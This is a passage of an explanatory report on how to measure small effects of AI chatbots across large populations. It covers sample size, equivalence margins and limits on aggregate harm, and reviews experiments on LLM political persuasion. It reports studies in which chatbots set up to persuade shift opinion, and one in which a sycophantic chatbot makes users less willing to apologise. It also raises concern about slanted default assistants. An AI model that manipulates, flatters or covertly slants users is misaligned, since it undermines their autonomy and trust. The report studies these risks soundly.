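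The experiment also measured mood only indirectly, by counting emotional words, and the analysis included only people who posted during the week. Hiding positive posts made users write about 3% fewer words. If it stopped some people from posting at all, the remaining users may have differed slightly from the control group, and a slight difference could matter for an effect of 0.02 SD. The journal's editor, Verma (2014), raised a separate concern in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

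*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports an even larger experiment. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Their turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher than that of users who saw no message. The standard error was 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.72. The researchers estimated that the message directly brought out 60,000 extra voters, but the same interval implies a range of about 9,000 to 110,000. They attributed another 280,000 votes to spillover among close friends.

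The experiment was much less precise than its title suggests. Only 613,096 users were in the control group, and the researchers could match only 6.3 million of all users to voting records. If they matched the control group at the same rate as everyone else, about 63,000 controls had matched records. An experiment with 125,000 matched users in each of two groups would have been about as precise. A third group of 611,044 saw the message without the pictures and had the same turnout as the control group. Bond and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that information alone works, but the standard error was 0.28 points, so an effect as large as 0.39 points remained possible.

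*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election. It compared about 14.5 million users who received the full treatment with 150,139 who received none of it. Turnout was 0.17 percentage points higher in the first group, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.40. Adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.44. Even with 14.5 million people in one group, the result was statistically significant only after this adjustment.

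Non-use also weakened the 2012 experiment, because only about two-thirds of the matched users logged in on election day. The researchers could not drop the others, since a phone notification had prompted some people in the treated group to log in. Rescaling the result to allow for non-use gave an effect of about 0.35 points among people who logged in. This is close to the 2010 figure, which makes it more plausible that the message affected turnout.

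Advertisers face a similar problem, although they can often measure both exposure and sales for each customer. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments with American retailers and financial firms, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. They concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks (one person observed for one week).

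*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) works through a typical retail campaign. The advertising costs $0.14 per person, and half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, so a 25% return requires $0.35 of extra sales per person. Sales average $7 per person with a standard deviation (SD) of $75, so the effect is less than 0.005 SD. An experiment with a million people per group would usually detect it. But if the estimate were exactly $0.35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about $0.14 to $0.56. The advertiser would know that the campaign had increased sales, but the result could be anything from losing half the money spent to doubling it.

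### The rule of three

Safety studies often look for serious events so rare that nobody in the study experiences one. If each person's risk is p, the chance that none of the n people has an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For samples of more than about 30 people, this is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

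*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against treating zero events as proof of safety, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance favours the rule for assigning a frequency to certain side effects found only after a drug goes on sale. Because the limit is not an estimate of the likely rate, this can make a side effect look more common than it is, especially if the original trials were small.

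If a developer reviewed 10,000 randomly chosen chatbot conversations and found no dangerous advice about doses, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. Across 20 billion conversations a year, that would be six million dangerous answers. Reviewing 10,000 conversations from only 200 users would provide less information, since the same person's questions tend to be similar.

The rule works only for events that reviewers can recognise and count. It can't help with the rise from 2.00% to 2.02%, because many people in any large group of users would have the bad outcome for other reasons.

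### What more people cannot fix

Enlarging a study or pooling small ones reduces random error but not bias. With 20,000 people per group, a bias of 0.01 SD is as large as the standard error, and in larger studies it becomes the main source of error.

A larger survey can be less accurate than a smaller one, as happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys from 2021 with official figures. One typically had about 25,000 respondents and the other about 2,700. Both overstated how many adults had received a first dose, but the larger survey overstated it by more. A true random sample of the larger survey's size would have had a margin of error of only about 0.6 percentage points.

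*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an earlier critique of large surveys, agrees that researchers should be cautious with biased samples but argues that these samples can suit some purposes, such as tracking trends. A bias that stays constant from month to month cancels out of a trend, just as a bias that affects both groups in an experiment equally cancels out of the difference between them.

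Comparisons without random assignment are rarely protected from bias caused by existing differences between the groups. Lewis and Rao imagined an advertisement that needs to persuade only one person in 6,000 to buy something. They calculated that if the people who saw it were already 10% more likely to buy than those who didn't, the bias would be 600 times the true effect. That figure is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points. If it means a relative increase, such as from 1% to 1.1%, the bias would be about six times the effect, which is still far too large for the comparison to be useful.

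Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it can't guarantee that researchers measure them equally well afterwards. Suppose the invented chatbot does no harm but encourages users to see a doctor, so that hospitals record 1% more cases, all of which would have happened anyway. The recorded risk would rise from 2.00% to 2.02%, and researchers would mistake better recording for harm, whatever the size of the trial.

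Dropout could distort the result as much. In a trial with 7.7 million people per group, the chatbot would cause about 1,540 extra cases. If the researchers lost track of 1,540 people with the bad outcome only in the chatbot group, the measured effect would disappear. If they lost track of 1,540 such people only in the comparison group, the measured effect would double. Either loss would be just 0.02% of the group.

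## Deciding how small an effect is too small to matter

No study can show that a chatbot has exactly no effect, because the data will always be compatible with an effect slightly above or below zero. At best, a study can show that any effect is smaller than some chosen size. Researchers call this size the smallest effect size of interest, and an effect smaller than this would not change a decision. They should choose it before they see the data.

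Researchers often skip this step and treat "not significant" as "no effect". Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, considered this a far greater problem in medicine than making too much of trivial but significant results. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, reported that 108 articles in one psychology journal had used the words "no effect", and that almost all of them had based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

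As studies grow, it becomes easier to mistake a statistically significant effect for one that matters. Facebook's emotion experiment, for example, was large enough to find a clearly significant effect of 0.02 SD, but statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect of that size matters.

### Equivalence tests

In an equivalence test, researchers set a margin on either side of zero and check whether the whole confidence interval for the effect lies inside it. The method comes from drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Drug regulations often set the margin, for example by treating differences of up to 20% as clinically irrelevant.

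The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data would be surprising if the true effect were at the lower margin, and the other does the same for the upper margin. Each has a 5% error rate, so researchers use a 90% confidence interval instead of the usual 95% one.

Lakens works through an example about food and morality. An early experiment had reported that people exposed to organic food made much harsher moral judgments, by 0.81 SD. In a repeat, 89 people exposed to organic food averaged 5.22 on a 7-point scale, and 95 people in a control group averaged 5.25. The margin was 0.384 points. With a pooled SD of 0.894, the calculation is:

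standard error = 0.894 × √(1/89 + 1/95) = 0.132

distance to the lower margin = (0.384 − 0.03) / 0.132 = 2.7 standard errors

distance to the upper margin = (0.384 + 0.03) / 0.132 = 3.1 standard errors

Both distances exceed the required 1.65, so the result counts as equivalent. The 90% interval, from −0.25 to +0.19 points, lies well inside the margin. The replicators based that margin on the effect that the original study, with 21 people per group, would have had a 33% chance of detecting. Their test therefore casts doubt on the original finding, but an effect smaller than 0.384 points could still exist and matter.

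Researchers can combine an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test. Suppose a developer decides that a change of less than 0.5 points on a 100-point wellbeing scale doesn't matter. A trial could then have any of these results:

| 90% interval for the chatbot's effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to +0.2 points | No effect detected, and any effect is smaller than the margin |
| −0.4 to −0.2 points | A real effect, but smaller than the margin |
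| −0.9 to −0.3 points | A real effect, which may or may not exceed the margin |
| −0.8 to +0.3 points | Undetermined |

Neither −0.3 to +0.2 nor −0.8 to +0.3 is statistically significant, but only the wider interval leaves room for harm beyond the margin.

### Ways to choose the margin

One approach is to find the smallest change that people notice. In *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, Anvari and Lakens (2021) asked 775 Dutch students and British adults to rate their positive and negative feelings on a 5-point scale. Two or five days later, the participants rated their feelings again. They also answered an "anchor" question, which asked directly whether they felt more positive, less positive or the same as before, and a similar question about negative feelings.

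Anvari and Lakens then took the average change in score among people who felt "a little more positive" and subtracted the average change among those who felt the same. This was necessary because even people who reported no change in their positive feelings scored 0.18 points lower the second time. The difference was 0.26 points, and the corresponding difference for people who felt "a little more negative" was 0.33 points. These differences are roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation.

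Individual changes varied a lot around the averages, and some people who said they felt more positive had lower scores than before. Answers to the anchor questions correlated with the measured changes at 0.47 for positive feelings and 0.42 for negative ones, somewhat below the minimum of 0.5 that other researchers have suggested. Anvari and Lakens advise against simply reusing their figures in other studies.

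A margin based on what people notice would allow a lot of harm in a product with 100 million users. If everyone's score on a depression questionnaire rose by 0.3 SD, about 2.2 million more people would score above a cut-off set 2 SD above the original mean. The approach also doesn't work for rare events, because people can't feel their risk rise from 2.00% to 2.02%.

Another approach is to compare the harm with the cost of preventing it. By this standard, smaller effects are worth fixing in products with more users. Suppose a developer could remove a harmful tendency from a chatbot for $10 million, and society would pay $10,000 to avoid each case. The change would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 1,000 cases, which is a risk difference of 0.1 percentage points with a million users, or 0.001 points with 100 million.

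Evaluators could also compare a chatbot's effect with those of influences that society already accepts. In *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, Funder and Ozer (2019) recommend judging effects against familiar ones. They use correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Taking an antihistamine, for instance, has a correlation of about 0.11 with relief from sneezing and a runny nose. They imagine a consultant choosing between two political television advertisements, one of which is more effective by a correlation of 0.05. They write that the choice is obviously consequential if 30 million people will see the advertisement. In an evenly split electorate, that correlation would mean a gap of five percentage points, or 1.5 million votes. A correlation of 0.05 is a generous assumption, since Facebook's message with pictures of friends raised turnout by only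 0.39 percentage points.

A chatbot's political influence may still matter even if it is no greater than that of an ordinary campaign advertisement. Viewers know that an advertisement is trying to persuade them, and rival campaigns can run their own, but people who ask a chatbot about a policy may expect a neutral answer. The chatbot's influence would also add to that of the advertising, so accepting the advertising's influence is not a reason to accept the combined effect.

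When researchers have no better basis for a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect they have the resources to test reliably. With 100 people per group, that is about 0.41 SD. This approach may be reasonable in basic psychology, where other researchers can follow up with a larger study. In a safety test it would be perverse, because a developer could get a more lenient margin by recruiting fewer people.

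Asking a panel of experts would at least take the choice away from the developer. In a study by Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026), most of the 57 memory researchers could name a smallest effect of interest for their field when given prepared materials. Choosing a margin for harm is harder because it also requires judging how much harm is acceptable, and expertise in memory or statistics doesn't settle that.

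### Working back from a limit on total harm

A decision-maker can also set the margin by dividing an aggregate harm limit, the largest total harm it will accept across all users, by the number of users. For the invented chatbot, a limit of 5,000 extra cases a year gives a margin of 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points.

The chatbot's true effect of 0.02 points is four times the margin, so no accurate study would clear it. But even a chatbot with no effect at all would be extremely hard to clear. Only harm counts against the limit, so a one-sided test is enough, and the upper end of the 90% interval has to fall below 0.005 points. The sample-size formula is the same as for detecting an effect, except that 1.645 replaces 1.96. For 80% power:

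n per group = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.00005² ≈ 97 million

Two groups of that size would contain 194 million people, almost twice the number who use the product. A full equivalence test, which must also rule out a benefit of more than 0.005 points, would need about 134 million people per group.

Even if the chatbot caused no extra cases, a trial of all 100 million users, half of them without the chatbot, could reliably show only that it causes fewer than about 7,000 a year. With a million people per group, the figure would be about 49,000. If the chatbot caused 2,500 extra cases a year, half the limit, the trial would need four times as many people to show that the effect is below the limit as it would if the chatbot caused none, because the true effect would be half as far from the limit.

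The trial has to be larger as a product gains users. With a billion users and the same limit, the margin would be 0.0005 points, and the trial would need about 9.7 billion people per group, more than the world's population. A developer that wanted to show it was within such a limit would need other kinds of evidence, probably as part of a safety case.

The limit of 5,000 extra cases doesn't follow from the arithmetic. People would presumably accept far more missed dental appointments than deaths. A separate limit for each product could also miss harm that many products cause together. If ten chatbots each had 10 million users and raised their risk by 0.02 percentage points, each would cause 2,000 extra cases and stay under the limit, but the total would be 20,000.

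### Individual and aggregate margins

A margin that makes sense for one person can be much too wide for a population, because an effect that no user would notice can still exceed a limit on total harm. The invented chatbot exposes each user to an extra risk of one in 5,000 a year. Someone who finds the chatbot useful could reasonably ignore that risk, but across all users it adds up to 20,000 cases, which the developer could not reasonably ignore if one change to the model would prevent them.

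A decision about one person, such as whether a doctor should advise a patient to stop using a chatbot, needs an individual margin. Releasing a model or changing its default behaviour affects all users at once, so those decisions need an aggregate margin.

Meeting an aggregate limit doesn't guarantee that each user is safe. A chatbot that caused 4,000 extra cases a year would be within the limit of 5,000. But if all those cases occurred among 40,000 vulnerable users, each would face an extra risk of ten percentage points. A developer would have to check both the total and the risk to the worst-affected users.

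### The dispute over small effects in psychology

Many experiments measure the effect of a single message or event, and psychologists disagree about whether such effects build up over time. Funder and Ozer use a 1985 example from the psychologist Robert Abelson, who calculated that a baseball player's skill has a correlation of only about 0.056 with his success in a single turn at bat. But players bat about 550 times in a season, so much of the luck averages out. If luck is independent from one turn to the next, the correlation between skill and the season's average is about 0.80.

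Funder and Ozer think many psychological effects work in a similar way. They accept that people can get used to a repeated stimulus until its effect levels off or disappears, but argue that the consequences may still build up. For example, someone who comes home from work exhausted may recover by the next morning, yet be slightly more likely to quarrel with her spouse every evening. After two years, that could damage the marriage. They also warn that small effects need especially careful measurement.

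Götz and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim, calling small effects "the indispensable foundation" of a cumulative psychology. They compared psychology to genetics, where many genes each contribute a little to a trait, and argued that small effects can become important over time and at scale.

In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) replied that a claim that small effects accumulate needs evidence, or at least an argument that someone could prove wrong. Their example is the Implicit Association Test, which is meant to measure unconscious bias. The test's supporters have claimed that small effects of such bias accumulate but, according to Primbs and colleagues, have neither demonstrated this nor specified how it would happen.

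Primbs and colleagues also object to a popular medical example, the correlation of only 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack. The correlation is that small because most people in such studies would never have had a heart attack. They borrow an analogy with bulletproof vests, which greatly help people who get shot but barely change the average outcome across everyone who wears one. They argue that psychologists usually study people who could all benefit from a treatment, so a small average effect may be small for everyone. Chatbots seem closer to the aspirin case, because most users would never have the bad outcome anyway.

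*Not all effects are indispensable*, by Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, examined 48 works that had cited Götz and colleagues by February 2022. Of these, 31 cited them to justify the importance of an effect, and none considered reasons why the effect might not matter. Anvari and colleagues want researchers to state what could amplify an effect outside the laboratory and what could counteract it. Facebook's voting message was amplified because it also affected the friends of people who saw it. Effects can be counteracted because mood tends to return to its usual level and people may resist attempts to influence them. Effects can also change between populations. American marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples were later tried with poorer couples at eight sites. They had positive effects at one site, no effects at six and negative effects at another.

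*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind Abelson's baseball example are unlikely to hold in psychological research. It also argues that long-term effects can be smaller than short-term ones even if people never get used to the influence.

The size of a long-run effect in standard deviations depends heavily on whether outcomes on different days are assumed to be independent. Suppose a chatbot lowers mood by 0.01 SD every day. If each person's moods on different days were unrelated, the daily fluctuations would mostly cancel out, and the effect on average mood over 550 days would be about 0.23 SD. But some people are generally happier than others, so moods on different days are correlated. If that correlation is 0.5, the effect on the 550-day average is only about 0.014 SD. The loss in points on the mood scale is the same in both cases.

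Götz and colleagues have since moved somewhat closer to their critics. According to Pangea Lab's *"Hot Paper" Spotlight*, their 2024 follow-up proposes either setting better benchmarks for each context or abandoning benchmarks altogether. Primbs and colleagues also want researchers to judge effects in context, by comparing them with their costs or with other effects in the same field.

For chatbots, the objections apply mainly to estimates based on a single conversation. A researcher who measured the effect of one conversation and multiplied it by 200 to estimate the effect of 200 conversations would be assuming that the effects accumulate, which is what the critics want demonstrated. If a year-long trial among typical users found that a chatbot raised their yearly risk by 0.02 percentage points, the result would already reflect a year of habituation and resistance, and researchers could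 multiply it by the number of users without assuming any further build-up.

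## Controlled experiments with a single conversation

Most of the direct evidence that chatbots change people's minds comes from experiments that measure one conversation at a time, usually about politics. A conversation with a chatbot often shifts opinion by ten percentage points or more, whereas Facebook's voting message raised turnout by 0.39 points. But multiplying those shifts in opinion by the number of people who use chatbots would give a badly wrong total.

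### What the experiments found

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points towards the model's side. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by an estimated 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Personalising the arguments added only 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64).

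These are points on an agreement scale, so a shift of 9.4 points doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Many may have moved a little without crossing the scale's midpoint.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin and colleagues, tested short conversations about the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. That is less than half the average shift on policy issues in Hackenburg's experiments, perhaps because most Americans had already made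 up their minds about both candidates.

Lin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had larger effects than political advertising usually does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the figures for advertising came from earlier experiments with different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le ran two experiments, with 19,145 people and seven models, that included a direct comparison. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge local residents. Some participants talked to a chatbot that argued in favour, some watched a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points (95% interval about 18.5 to 22.1), and the video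 by 13.5 points (about 11 to 16).

Their comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers instead took the video's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. They estimated an effect of 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In the second experiment, which mostly used newer models, the effects ranged from 11.8 points for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intervals were wide and overlapped because the effects varied with the issue and with the side the chatbot took.

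In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders by analysing 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported the study. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, which separates the effect of the arguments from any effect of talking to a chatbot. The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points.

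| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The AI could also change what people did with their money. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group (16.6 to 26.0). Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 6.6 pence more (1.5 to 11.6). A £1 bonus is a very small stake, so the result is weak evidence about votes or medical decisions.

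Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Under those limits, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching (difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

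Chen, Kalla and Le found less support for this explanation. Telling models to rely on information made no overall difference to how persuasive they were. It seemed to make Claude and Grok more persuasive but made OpenAI's GPT models considerably less so. The disagreement matters outside politics too, because if densely packed facts persuade people, an ordinary informative answer could shift a user's views without anyone intending it.

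### Influence that nobody intended

Hackenburg and Wagner's paper cites research in which everyday political exchanges with chatbots shifted users' views, including one study in which the chatbots had no instructions to persuade.

Flattery can have a similar effect. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin describes a study in *Science* in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. (Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, also worked on both of Hackenburg's studies.) Half the participants talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with users and validate them, and half to one that was not sycophantic. Afterwards, the first group were more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to think they should apologise.

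The same study found that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure measures the chatbots' answers, not any change in users.

A chatbot can also change its users by informing them. In three experiments, Macdonald (2026) invited nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who supported no party to discuss their priorities with a chatbot designed to explain where the parties stood, and reported big effects on their knowledge. Some of them might vote differently as a result, but few people would call that harm.

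### Why the effects are so large

If answers on a 100-point opinion scale have a standard deviation (SD) of 30 points, the average shift of 9.4 points is about 0.3 SD, roughly 15 times the effect in Facebook's emotion experiment. The difference is mostly due to how researchers run these studies.

Participants in these experiments are paid for their attention. In the comparison with experts, they earned about £12 an hour and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Few people give a political message that much attention in ordinary life. But money doesn't fully explain their attention, because participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, yet they continued for an average of seven.

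The researchers also tell the model to persuade, and nobody argues the other side. A user who asks the same model an open question about immigration would probably get a more balanced answer. Most of the headline figures are based on answers participants give within minutes of the conversation, and much of the effect fades over the following weeks and months.

Participants might also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain their results, because some of the effect was still detectable months later. That is a good reason to believe some opinions really changed, but politeness could still have inflated the effect measured right after the conversation.

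### Few people choose these conversations

An experiment delivers its message to everyone in the treatment group, but outside the laboratory, somebody first has to get people to take part. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people with Meta advertisements that offered $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

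Campaigns that use AI to text voters report similar rates. A partner at Vector Political, which provides the service, told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per 100 texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both statements could be true if many replies don't lead to a conversation or if the firm texts the same person several times.

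In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Tappin argues that an ordinary message that many people see will usually have more influence than a very persuasive one that few people see. This is because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

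Low exposure also makes persuasion expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertising. This seems to favour chatbots, but the comparison depends heavily on one assumption. The researchers put the cost of showing an advertisement at five cents. In their survey experiment, a video still raised support for a policy by about five percentage points five weeks later. They assumed that only 1% of that effect would survive in real life, where people barely watch, which means one persuaded voter per 2,000 views:

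$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14%, which would reduce the cost to about $7. But they also assumed that the chatbot would be as persuasive in real life as in the experiment, which they acknowledge may be too generous, since people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did. The figures therefore don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to persuade people.

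### What the chatbot replaces

A population estimate also depends on what users would have done without the chatbot. Tappin argues that this counterfactual can change the direction of an effect as well as its size. The sycophancy study compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less agreeable one. In one experiment, the researchers had told the less agreeable chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Few people have a confidant like that, and many would otherwise have talked to a spouse or friend, who might have taken their side even more readily than the sycophantic chatbot did.

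The 49% figure has the same weakness, because the humans in that comparison were mostly strangers on the internet and advice columnists. The study shows that a more agreeable chatbot affects people differently from a less agreeable one, which helps developers choose between them. But it doesn't show whether chatbots leave people less willing to apologise than they would be without them.

Other research that Tappin discusses gives different answers for different alternatives:

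| Outcome | Chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after 15 minutes | Watching YouTube, or sitting alone with one's thoughts | Chatbot better |
| Loneliness after 15 minutes | Talking to a stranger online | About the same |
| Accuracy of beliefs about crime and vaccines | Looking nothing up | Chatbot better |
| Accuracy of beliefs about crime and vaccines | Searching the web | No detectable difference |
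| Accuracy of beliefs about science | Reading material by experts | Mixed, sometimes worse |

Most of these studies used older models, so the results may be out of date. They also leave out some obvious alternatives, such as spending time with friends.

For political persuasion, the relevant comparison is with what the campaign would otherwise have done. Hackenburg and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model added only 2.9 more. A campaign that replaced written messages with conversations would gain those 2.9 points if as many people took part in the conversations as would have read the messages. The gain would be smaller if the opposing campaign had an equally good chatbot.

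The same problem arises in the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative systems that cause significant harm by leading people to take decisions they "would not have otherwise taken". According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines seem to specify what "otherwise" means. It could mean using no AI, using a different version of the same system, or getting information from somewhere else.

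### From an experiment to a population

Suppose a campaign invites 100 million people to talk to a chatbot about college fees for immigrants. Assume the chatbot is as persuasive as those in Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, and that people accept the invitation at the same rate as those who saw the paid Meta advertisement.

| Assumption | Calculation | Extra supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody has the conversation | 100 million × 20.3% | 20.3 million |
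| Only 73 in 8,253 have it | 885,000 × 20.3% | about 180,000 |
| Those people would otherwise have watched the campaign's video | 885,000 × (20.3% − 13.5%) | about 60,000 |

Exposure affects the total far more than any other factor. Adjusting for it divides the total by 113, compared with three for the video. Choosing the strongest instead of the weakest model in the second experiment would change the total by a factor of about 1.6. The final figure of 60,000 equals an average effect of 0.06 percentage points across the 100 million people, whereas the experiment found an effect of more than 20 points.

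All these totals measure the effect immediately after the conversation. They also assume that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid participants, and that they would otherwise have watched the video just as attentively. If they would have ignored the video, the total would be closer to 180,000. If they would have had a long conversation with a good canvasser, it could be lower than 60,000. Low exposure can reduce the total almost to zero, but only a change in what people would have done otherwise can turn a harm into a benefit.

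A single-conversation experiment can find effects that a study of ordinary users would miss. Suppose all 20,000 extra cases in the invented example came from 885,000 users who had one particular kind of conversation, and that these users' risk would otherwise have been 2.00%. The conversation would then have raised their risk by about 2.3 percentage points. An experiment that gave everyone in one group that conversation would need only about 930 people per group for 80% power, compared with 7.7 million in a trial of ordinary users. However, the researchers would first have to know which kind of conversation to test, and they could hardly justify the experiment if they expected serious harm.

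### Why low exposure may not be reassuring

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by Nyhan and colleagues, predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI becomes widespread, and that it will remain difficult to change public opinion lastingly on a large scale. Researchers who are more worried can accept everything in the calculation except the assumption that exposure will stay low.

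CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported in October that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI text conversations before the US midterm elections. One provider, Convos, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July, it had reached about half that target.

Warning people that they are talking to an AI may not help much. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose this in the first message, but Chen and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasion between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that claimed to be human. In the comparison with expert persuaders, people were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

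The more serious objection is that an assistant people already use doesn't have to recruit anyone, because some of its users ask about politics without being paid or seeing an advertisement. They may not realise that an answer favours one side. Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Chen and colleagues worry about malicious actors gaining control of assistants that people trust for political advice.

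In that situation, even a weak effect could matter. Suppose 30 million of the 100 million users ask their usual chatbot about a policy during a year, and a slight slant in its answers raises support by 0.5 percentage points. That would add 150,000 supporters, nearly as many as the 180,000 from the campaign's chatbot, although the effect on each person is only one-fortieth as large. The number added would be smaller if some users would otherwise have gotten an equally slanted answer from a search engine or a rival chatbot.

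No experiment has shown that default assistants have an effect of this size, and the existing experiments would be unlikely to detect it. If about half the population supports the policy, an effect of 0.5 percentage points is 0.01 SD. Detecting that reliably takes about 157,000 people per group, or fewer if the analysis adjusts for earlier opinions. Hackenburg's three experiments had fewer than 77,000 participants in total, and they tested models set up to persuade rather than default assistants.

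## Experiments with repeated use: accumulation and decay

Many people use the same chatbot for months or years. The long-run effect could be much larger or much smaller than the effect of one conversation, depending on how much each new conversation adds and how quickly earlier effects fade.

### A simple model

Suppose each week of use adds an amount δ (delta) to the effect, and a share r of the existing effect survives to the next week. After n weeks, the total is:

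δ + δr + δr² + … + δrⁿ⁻¹ = δ(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is less than 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total levels off at δ / (1 − r). With a δ of 0.01 SD, the model gives:

| Weekly retention (r) | After 8 weeks | After a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD | 0.02 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.057 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| 0.98 | 0.075 SD | 0.33 SD | 0.50 SD |
| 1 | 0.08 SD | 0.52 SD | No limit |

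The eventual effect is most sensitive to retention, r, when r is close to 1. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.98 makes the eventual effect five times as large, but after eight weeks the accumulated effects differ by less than 0.02 SD. An eight-week trial would need about 50,000 people per group to detect that difference reliably.

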